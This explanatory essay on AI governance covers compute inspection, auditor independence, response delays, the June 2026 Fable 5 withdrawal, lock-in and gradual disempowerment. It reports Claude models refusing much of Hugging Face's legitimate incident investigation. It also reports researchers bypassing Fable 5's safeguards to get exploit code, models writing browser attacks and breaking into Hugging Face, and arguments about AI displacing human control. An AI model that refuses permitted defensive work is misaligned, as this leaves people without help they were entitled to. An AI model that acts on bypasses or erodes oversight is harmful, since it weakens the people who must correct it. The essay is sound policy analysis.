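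Suppose an owner has 100,000 chips and uses 29,000 of them for a secret run of 10²⁶ operations. Inspectors who check ten chips have a 97% chance of picking at least one of the 29,000. If the owner instead uses 290 chips for a secret run of 10²⁴ operations, checking 300 chips gives inspectors only a 58% chance of picking one, and they would have to check about 1,000 to reach 95%. A single inspection of a few chips is therefore likely to catch a large violation, and repeated inspections could catch smaller ones.

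These odds hold only if the inspectors have a complete list of chips, since they cannot choose an unlisted, smuggled chip, and if owners cannot tamper with the records. Preventing tampering would probably require new security features in the hardware. Developers would be reluctant to let foreign inspectors repeat their training, because doing so would expose their methods. Also, in much of today's training, a model attempts problems and learns from the results. Most of the computing goes into producing the attempts, so it resembles ordinary use of the model.

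Treaty members could start with an inventory of chips and add checks on how the chips are used as those checks become reliable. Until then, they would know more about how many chips a rival has than about what it is doing with them.

### Auditors under the White House accord

An auditor inside a company could examine what satellites and chip inventories miss, including unreleased models and how staff use them. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a White House accord promising outside audits. They also promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to have an independent board committee at each company review progress. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the government announced no means of enforcement and that President Trump called the commitments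 "morally binding".

The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some in December. By 31 December 2026, each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the companies will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by then. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They may also start a month before the companies have standards to audit against.

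Each company hires its own auditor and can presumably replace it, which limits the auditor's independence. The board committees may be independent of management, but their members still owe duties to the company. The government depends on the companies to disclose incidents. Its AI task force told them in October to report incidents themselves, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

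Internal teams can also lose arguments with executives. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored security concerns that its staff raised months before a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI now faces a lawsuit over the hack.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that auditors report more honestly when the firms they inspect don't hire them. Factories there had to pay private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figure was above it. Esther Duflo and co-authors changed the system for a randomly chosen half of 473 factories (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements.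 The auditors became 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

The government could assign and pay AI auditors in the same way, using fees from the six companies. Repeating the auditors' measurements would be harder than in Gujarat, where a second technician could return to the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. AI auditors have no agreed measure of whether a model is safe.

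## Whether institutions can keep pace with AI

Detecting a violation helps only if someone can act on it before the situation changes. Critics of AI regulation often object that the technology moves too fast for this. One way to test the objection is to compare how quickly a process grows with how long people take to respond to it.

### Measuring the delay

If a process doubles every d months and the response takes L months, then before the response takes effect the process grows by a factor of

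2^(L/d).

A process that doubles every year grows eightfold during a three-year response. If it doubles every six months, it grows 64-fold.

Computing capacity is the easiest part of AI to count. Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total has grown by a factor of about 3.3 each year since 2022. The table applies the formula to AI and to an example from each older case, using growth rates from around the time of the warning.

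| What grew | Warning | Rule | Rule takes effect | Doubling time | Growth during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production of the two main CFCs | 1974, chemists' hypothesis | 1987, Montreal Protocol | 1996, production ends in rich countries | 6 years | 13 times |
| Fossil carbon dioxide emissions | 1988, testimony to the US Senate | 1997, Kyoto Protocol | World emissions are not yet falling | 23 years | 3 times by 2026 |
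| Fishing power off Newfoundland | 1989, lower estimate of the cod stock | 1992, closure | 1992 | 35 years | 1.06 times |
| Credit default swaps | 2003, Warren Buffett's letter to shareholders | 2010, Dodd-Frank Act | 2013 | 1 year | 1,000 times |
| Use of rent-setting software | 2022, press investigation | 2025, state laws | January 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |
| AI computing capacity | March 2023, open letter asking for a pause | 2024, EU AI Act | August 2026, fines possible for general-purpose models | 7 months | 58 times |

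The last column shows what would have happened if growth had continued at the same rate, but often it did not. CFC production stalled after 1974 as Americans gave up CFC spray cans, so the treaty's members faced a much smaller problem than the formula predicts. The market for credit default swaps, which insure lenders against a borrower's failure to pay, grew more than twentyfold by the end of 2007, but the financial crisis then shrank it before the new rules applied. The column also doesn't account for how bad the problem already was. Fishing power in the cod fishery hardly changed in three years, but the closure still came too late because the stock was already failing.

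AI capacity doubled almost six times between the warning and August 2026, more than CFCs or carbon dioxide would have, but less than credit default swaps. Other parts of the EU's law applied sooner, including bans on certain AI practices from February 2025, after about three doublings. The EU was also relatively quick because it had proposed its law two years before the open letter. Growth may now be slowing a little. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If total capacity settled at that rate, it would grow 24-fold over a delay of the same length.

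### Improvement, action and evidence

More computing power does not proportionally increase what AI can do, much less the harm it causes. Forecasters often use the task horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured in human working time. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on benchmark tests with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the forecast horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so regulators might have several doubling times longer than the forecasts imply before AI can do real tasks of the forecast length. But progress on tests has not slowed. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend on an index that combines many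 benchmarks.

AI systems can also act quickly once people use them, and the closest older case is automated trading. The five-second trading halt of 2010 worked because software imposed it. AI agents can do damage before an official has read the first report. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, used fixes that had not yet reached users to write working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. Agents are also becoming more numerous, faster, or both. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run them grew much more than raw computing power, which increased 2.6×. No legislature can respond at this speed, so safeguards have to be in place beforehand.

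Some AI harms become evident much sooner than others. A cyberattack may come to light within days, like a bank run. Fake pornographic videos of real people began spreading from online forums in 2017, but governments only started trying to regulate them in 2019, according to Route Fifty's *AI is moving fast. Climate policy provides valuable lessons*. By then, users had found new ways to cause harm that the rules did not cover. The loss of human control over AI resembles ozone depletion in 1974, when chemists could explain how the damage would happen but nobody had measured any. The ozone hole became known eleven years later. Computing capacity for AI could double almost nineteen times in a period that long.

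### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma, now named after him, that explains why regulators so often seem to act at the wrong time. When a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

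Suppose a technology may be dangerous, and two years of use will show whether it is. If society imposes a permanent limit now, it loses 10. If it waits, it loses nothing if the technology is safe and 60 if it is dangerous, with 20 from the damage and 40 from a limit that has become harder to impose. If it imposes a temporary limit, it loses 4 over the two years, and another 10 if the danger proves real and it makes the limit permanent.

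| Chance that the technology is dangerous | Permanent limit now | Wait | Temporary limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 30% | 10 | 18 | 7 |
| 80% | 10 | 48 | 12 |

The temporary limit is the cheapest choice when the chance of danger is between 8% and 60%. If the technology spread faster and waiting cost 120 instead of 60, the temporary limit would be cheaper than waiting at any chance above about 4%. Collingridge similarly advised governments to prefer decisions they could easily correct later, because he thought better forecasts would not solve the problem.

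The example assumes that regulators can still learn whether the technology is dangerous during two years of restraint. If nobody may use a system, some of its effects will stay unknown, so a temporary limit needs to allow testing. It also needs an end date or a condition for lifting it. Otherwise it becomes permanent, even though the government was not yet ready to choose a permanent limit.

### Rules that change without a new treaty

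Members of the ozone treaty can tighten its existing limits through an adjustment, which needs no new ratifications. They first try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries binds every member. An adjustment takes effect six months after official notice.

In June 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol used an adjustment to set an end date for the main CFCs and an amendment to add new chemicals. The adjustment took effect in March 1991. The amendment needed twenty ratifications, took effect in August 1992 and bound only the countries that had ratified it. If AI capacity doubles every seven months, it would reach about 2.3 times its starting level in the time the adjustment took and about 12 times in the time the amendment took.

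An AI treaty could let its members lower a compute limit in the same way. But governments accepted the ozone procedure for a short list of chemicals whose uses they understood. They would probably be more reluctant to let other countries vote on limits to a technology their own armed forces rely on.

Some rules apply automatically. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer whose model passes 10²⁵ operations in training has to notify the European Commission within two weeks, and then has extra duties unless it can show that the model does not pose systemic risk. The rule takes effect without anyone first judging a test result, which companies' capability thresholds require, and the Commission can change the compute threshold without a new law. However, compute may become a poorer guide to danger. Automatic rules also fail if officials can ignore them, as Canadian ministers did when the usual rule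 called for a much lower cod limit.

A legislature can also give officials a power before they need it. Under American export rules based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires a licence for a particular export, without the usual public consultation. The department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. According to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), it probably used the same power in June 2026 to restrict access to an AI model for the first time.

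### The June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, the government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours.

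The government let some American organisations resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners", according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to general use the next day. Computing capacity grows by about 1% in three days, so in this case the government's response easily kept pace with that growth.

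The evidence for the order is much more doubtful. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and its main cloud provider, had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the method enabled "the operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that it had received only verbal evidence.

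Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it then tested other models and that all of them could reproduce the exploit code, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 took little away from attackers. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and thought the government's response was "way out of line" with it, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The public evidence suggests that the government overreacted, but most of it comes from Anthropic, which also gave Moussouris the report, and the government has not published its own case.

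The dispute led Anthropic to train a new filter that blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks more coding requests that are harmless.

Governments and companies had no agreed way to judge how serious such a bypass is. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun to draft a standard. It would score how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The Amazon method would probably score low on the first measure. If a standard like this were already in place, officials could act quickly and still have to explain why. But a standard written by developers might favour developers.

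The legal basis is also uncertain. Rozenshtein considers it plausible, but doubts that using a model on a company's servers counts as an export. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover such access. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog also finds the export rules a strained fit.

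Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order for voluntary government reviews of up to 30 days before a model's release. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that the order ruled out mandatory licensing, and argues that the letter imposed it with even less process. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that usually disagrees with the free-market R Street, also sees de facto licensing. OpenAI limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the government's request, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

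A power that officials can use within hours is also easy to use unfairly. The government was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military contracts and reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a procedure. Such a law could still let officials suspend a model immediately but require them to present their evidence to a court within days.

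### Acting across borders

The June order affected users worldwide because Anthropic runs its models on servers it controls. The United States can probably impose orders with the same reach on other American developers. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. Few other governments could force a leading model to be withdrawn worldwide.

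But American officials could not withdraw Kimi K2.7, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Using the power to withdraw models may also weaken it. An industry source in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) warned that foreign customers would be slower to commit to American AI if they thought Washington could switch it off. If they moved to models from other countries, the next order would reach fewer people. A joint procedure with other governments might reassure those customers, but each decision would take longer.

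### AI as an aid to regulators

Regulators can use AI to speed up their own work. Miyuki Hino and co-authors (2018) used machine learning to predict which American facilities would fail a water-pollution inspection. They calculated that sending inspectors to the riskiest sites could uncover about seven times as many violations as existing practice. The estimate fell to about twice as many when every site kept some chance of inspection and each state stayed within its budget. Both figures are projections from past records, and polluters might adapt if they learned how the program chose sites.

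AI can also reveal activity that nobody reports. Fernando Paolo and co-authors (2024) used it to find ships in satellite images and concluded that about three quarters of industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking systems. A fisheries agency could not have searched that many images by hand.

The evidence is weaker for work that depends on judgment. In June 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa for tasks such as summarising safety reports. Some employees soon told CNN that it cited studies that did not exist, so they had to check its answers. A tool that needs such checking saves time only if the checking is faster than doing the work without it.

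Faster analysis also shortens only part of the response. Suppose a rule takes 24 months: six for analysis and 18 for negotiation, votes and compliance. If AI makes the analysis ten times faster, the total falls to 18.6 months. With a doubling time of seven months, growth before the rule takes effect falls from about elevenfold to about sixfold. That helps, but the 18 months of negotiation, votes and compliance would still allow almost sixfold growth.

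Developers usually have better tools than officials, since they can use models they have not released. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to its models, along with staff and computing power for testing. This would help officials keep up, but they would depend on the company they were checking.

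## Dependence on the technology being restrained

Officials who use AI to keep up with its developers may hesitate to restrict a technology that their own offices need. Companies, hospitals and armies could become reluctant too. Economists call it lock-in when past investment and habit make an activity hard to give up.

### How fossil fuels became hard to leave

*Understanding carbon lock-in* (Unruh, 2000) uses the car to explain how lock-in develops. In 1885 the petrol engine looked like the least promising replacement for the horse, because it was noisy, complicated and dangerous. But petrol was very cheap, and chance events helped, such as the closing of the horse troughs where steam cars took on water. As sales grew, mass production lowered the price, and buyers became confident that the technology would last.

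Roads made cars more useful, and drivers paid fuel taxes that governments spent on more roads. Technical schools trained mechanics, universities opened departments of highway engineering, and car workers formed a union. Makers of cement, rubber and paving bricks lobbied for road building. A rival engine then had to compete with the equipment, skills, jobs and political support that had grown up around petrol.

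These ties can delay a change that almost everyone wants. American air traffic control still ran on equipment from the 1950s and 1960s when Unruh wrote, although the government had spent nearly two decades and more than $41 billion trying to replace it. He considers lock-in persistent but not permanent, since gas lamps replaced whale oil and electric lamps replaced gas. Unruh (2002) later argued that escaping lock-in may require outside pressure. His account has no formal model, so it can't show how much of fossil fuel's continued use is due to lock-in and how much to its low price.

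### What made leaving affordable

Germany's 2020 coal phase-out law set 2038 as the latest closing date, offered coal regions up to €40 billion and promised about €4.35 billion to companies that burn lignite, the dirtiest kind of coal. The distant deadline meant that many miners could retire before their jobs ended, but it also allowed up to 18 more years of emissions.

In Newfoundland, whole towns depended on cod, and compensation came only after the fish were gone. When Canada closed the fishery in 1992, it first offered fishers $225 a week. Some tried to break into the room where the minister was announcing it, and the government raised the maximum to $406. A later programme cost about C$1.9 billion, mostly for income support. By the end of the 1990s, snow crab and shrimp brought in more money than cod had, but they employed fewer people. The province lost about a tenth of its population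 between 1991 and 2001. If ministers had been able to offer such payments in 1989, they might have found it easier to accept the lower catch limit their scientists' rule called for.

How hard it is to stop relying on a bank depends on whether another bank can take over its customers. In September 2008 the British government moved the savings accounts of a failing mortgage lender, Bradford & Bingley, to a rival over a weekend. Two weeks later it could not do the same for Royal Bank of Scotland, whose assets exceeded Britain's yearly economic output. Millions of people and businesses relied on the bank for wages and payments, and no competitor could take them all on. The government put £45.5 billion into the bank and had lost about £10 billion of it by the time it sold its last shares in 2025.

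### Gradual disempowerment

Fishers, miners and bank customers had some power over their governments because they worked, paid taxes and voted. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could take away that power. In their view, economies and states serve people reasonably well largely because they need people in order to function. If AI replaces workers, taxpayers and officials, that need disappears, and people lose the means to stop being replaced.

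The economic loop begins with wages. About 60% of American national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so companies mostly produce what people want. If AI does the work, less money reaches workers and companies have less reason to serve them. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to those that do not. People also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which leaves employers with fewer skilled applicants and more reason to automate. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first lose work to teams of humans and AI assistants, which could outcompete them by being more efficient even if the teams' work drifted from human values.

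A similar loop could weaken citizens' influence over the state. Suppose taxes on wages bring in 80 of every 100 dollars of a government's revenue. A strike by half of all workers would cost it 40 dollars. If AI companies come to pay most of the taxes and wages bring in only 10 dollars, the same strike would cost it 5. Soldiers and police officers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but a government with automated forces would not need their consent. Elections might continue while officials relied on AI to draft laws that few people could understand.

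Kulveit and colleagues point to states that rely on oil revenue and can therefore ignore their citizens. The evidence on oil is mixed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) replied that oil began to harm democracy in the 1970s, when governments took control of oil income from foreign companies. If they are right, who collects the profits from AI will matter a great deal. *Position* (2026) argues for taxing AI use soon, before governments lose their reasons to care about displaced workers. It weakens its case by claiming that most people in oil states such as Saudi Arabia live in abject poverty.

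Ideas have so far needed people to spread them, and communities that adopted very destructive ones tended to fail. AI systems can now write, recommend and discuss ideas, so a harmful idea might spread without that check. A small example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and some models from other companies now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting.

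*Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and treats culture as the starting point of the whole process, citing the political effects of social media. A large experiment by Andrew Guess and co-authors (2023) gives reason for caution. They replaced the algorithmic feeds of thousands of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 American election, and found no significant change in polarisation. But everyone else kept the usual feed, so the study could not measure an effect on society as a whole.

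A remedy in one area can create a problem in another. If a government supports unemployed citizens with money from AI profits, they can still buy what they need, but they now depend on the government, which no longer depends on them. If the government polices AI-made culture to protect citizens, it gains influence over what they believe.

Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of response:

- **Measurement:** track AI's share of the economy, how many major company decisions AI makes, and how complex laws are becoming.
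- **Limits on AI's influence:** require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI ownership of assets, and tax AI revenue progressively.
- **Stronger human influence:** make democratic processes faster and more representative, give people AI delegates that argue for their interests, and build better forecasting tools.
- **Research on whole systems:** work out how a society of people and AI systems could continue to serve people.

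They expect the limits to be mostly stopgaps. The more a limit costs, the stronger the incentive to evade it, and a country that restrains itself may lose influence to countries that do not. They concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

### Objections to the argument

One objection is that earlier machines also displaced people, who then found other work and kept their political rights. Kulveit and colleagues answer that looms and calculators took over narrow tasks, whereas AI may also be better at whatever new tasks people move into. In their simple model, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so good wages today would not refute their argument. The argument requires AI to keep improving until it can do nearly everything. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming this uninterrupted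 progress. If people remained necessary for even a few valuable tasks, they would keep some bargaining power.

Critics also object, as Critch's readers did to the production web, that people would keep control if each AI system faithfully served its user. They add that shareholders, directors and ministers could each follow an assistant's advice on how to keep their power, without waiting for an agreement with the others. Defenders of the argument reply that most AI will belong to companies and governments, and that a system can serve an institution without serving the people in it. Like Critch, they expect organisations that pause to consult people to lose to faster ones.

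Part of this dispute is about whether keeping people in control has a one-time cost or a yearly one. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth and only one keeps people in control. If this costs it 10% of its wealth once, and both groups then grow at the same rate, it keeps 47% of the total indefinitely. If its wealth instead grows by 8% a year while the other group's grows by 10%, its share falls to 29% after 50 years and 14% after 100. It would still be far richer than when it started, so it would lose influence long before it lost its livelihood.

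Other critics think the nearer danger is that a few people use obedient AI to take power from everyone else. They would do more to control who can command the most capable systems. Defenders reply that in a slow transition, a power grab is hard to distinguish from an effort to keep up with competitors. Both scenarios start the same way, because a small group also becomes freer to act when it no longer needs workers, soldiers or taxpayers. The further step, in which even the owners lose control to the institutions they run, has the least support.

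### How much people depend on AI now

AI developers are among the heaviest users of AI. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) cites Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, which says Claude writes about 90% of the company's code. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from almost none in February. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work there. Anthropic has urged other developers to publish similar figures.

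Government use is growing too. The US Government Accountability Office counted 282 uses of generative AI at 11 federal agencies in 2024, up from 32 in 2023. In a British trial in autumn 2024, 20,000 civil servants given an AI assistant reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. If that estimate is accurate, they would lose about 6% of their working time without the assistant, which their departments could probably manage.

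Heavy use alone does not make a technology impossible to give up. The difficulty also depends on how long the technology takes to replace.

| | Share of work AI does | Daily loss without AI | Days to find a replacement | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 90% | $1 million | 1 | $1 million |
| Company B | 5% | $200,000 | 180 | $36 million |

Company B uses much less AI but depends on it more. Even that kind of dependence need not lead to disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic way to regain their influence.

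The best recent evidence on replacement times comes from an American investigation of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In a November 2026 report with the House select committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares these models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but rural phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports a warning that removing Chinese models once they are widely used would also take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

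The evidence from companies so far suggests a shorter time. The committee writes in its foreword that replacing models built into other products "can take months of work". The delivery company DoorDash told investigators that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system but could stop using most of the others almost immediately, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). A company under investigation has some reason to overstate how easily it can switch. Airbnb uses Chinese models for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, but that number does not show how quickly it could switch.

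A company may also depend on a model without knowing it. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own-brand model on a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and the public learned this only when an independent developer identified the underlying model. The chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials" listing for buyers the models a product contains.

Replacing a Chinese model with an American one leaves a company just as dependent on AI, so DoorDash's estimates are little help in predicting what would happen if a government tried to withdraw a whole class of AI systems. Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 was also a weak test, because customers had used the model for only three days. Limits on training new models would disrupt users less, because they could keep the systems they already have. Resistance would come mainly from developers, chip-makers and investors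 who have planned for continued growth.

### Keeping a way out

Regulators can act against a single AI developer more easily when its customers can move their work to another supplier's model. Customers can sometimes switch quickly. The startup Lindy moved all its traffic to the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4 because it was ten times cheaper, according to Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026). ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection into a governance test* reports that DoorDash divides its automated code review between a Moonshot model and Anthropic's Fable 5.

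A second supplier can also help in an emergency. After two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate with Claude models, but they refused much of the work because it involved reverse-engineering an attack. Hugging Face then used a version of the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, according to Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership*. A ban on Chinese models would have removed that option, so a government that wants to reduce one kind of dependence may need to make sure another fallback exists.

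Finance has gone furthest in requiring exit plans. Since January 2025, EU rules have required banks to prepare and test plans for leaving technology suppliers that support critical services. It is too early to tell how well these plans work, and a planned move can still go wrong. In 2018, TSB's failed move off its former owner's computer system cost the bank about £330 million.

Portability doesn't help if all the available models have to stop at once. People then need a way to work without AI. Ukraine's power grid had a comparable fallback when hackers took over the control systems of three electricity companies in December 2015 and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Workers drove to the substations, switched the equipment to manual and restored supply within about six hours. They could do this because the grid still had manual controls and enough people who knew how to use them.

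Such skills can fade quickly. Krzysztof Budzyń and co-authors (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the tool arrived and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

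Some skills fade faster than others. Stephen Casner and co-authors (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation switched off. Their hand-flying was mostly intact, but many struggled to keep track of the aircraft's position and decide what to do next. Organisations that use AI may therefore need to practise judgment and planning as well as routine procedures.

Practicing work without AI costs money every year and helps only in an emergency, so a company under competitive pressure has reason to skip it. Regulators could require it of every company, as they require all banks to hold capital. A hospital might have to run its main services without AI for one day every three months and report how many patients it treated. If the number fell from one drill to the next, officials would know that the hospital was becoming more dependent on AI in time for it to hire and train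 people.
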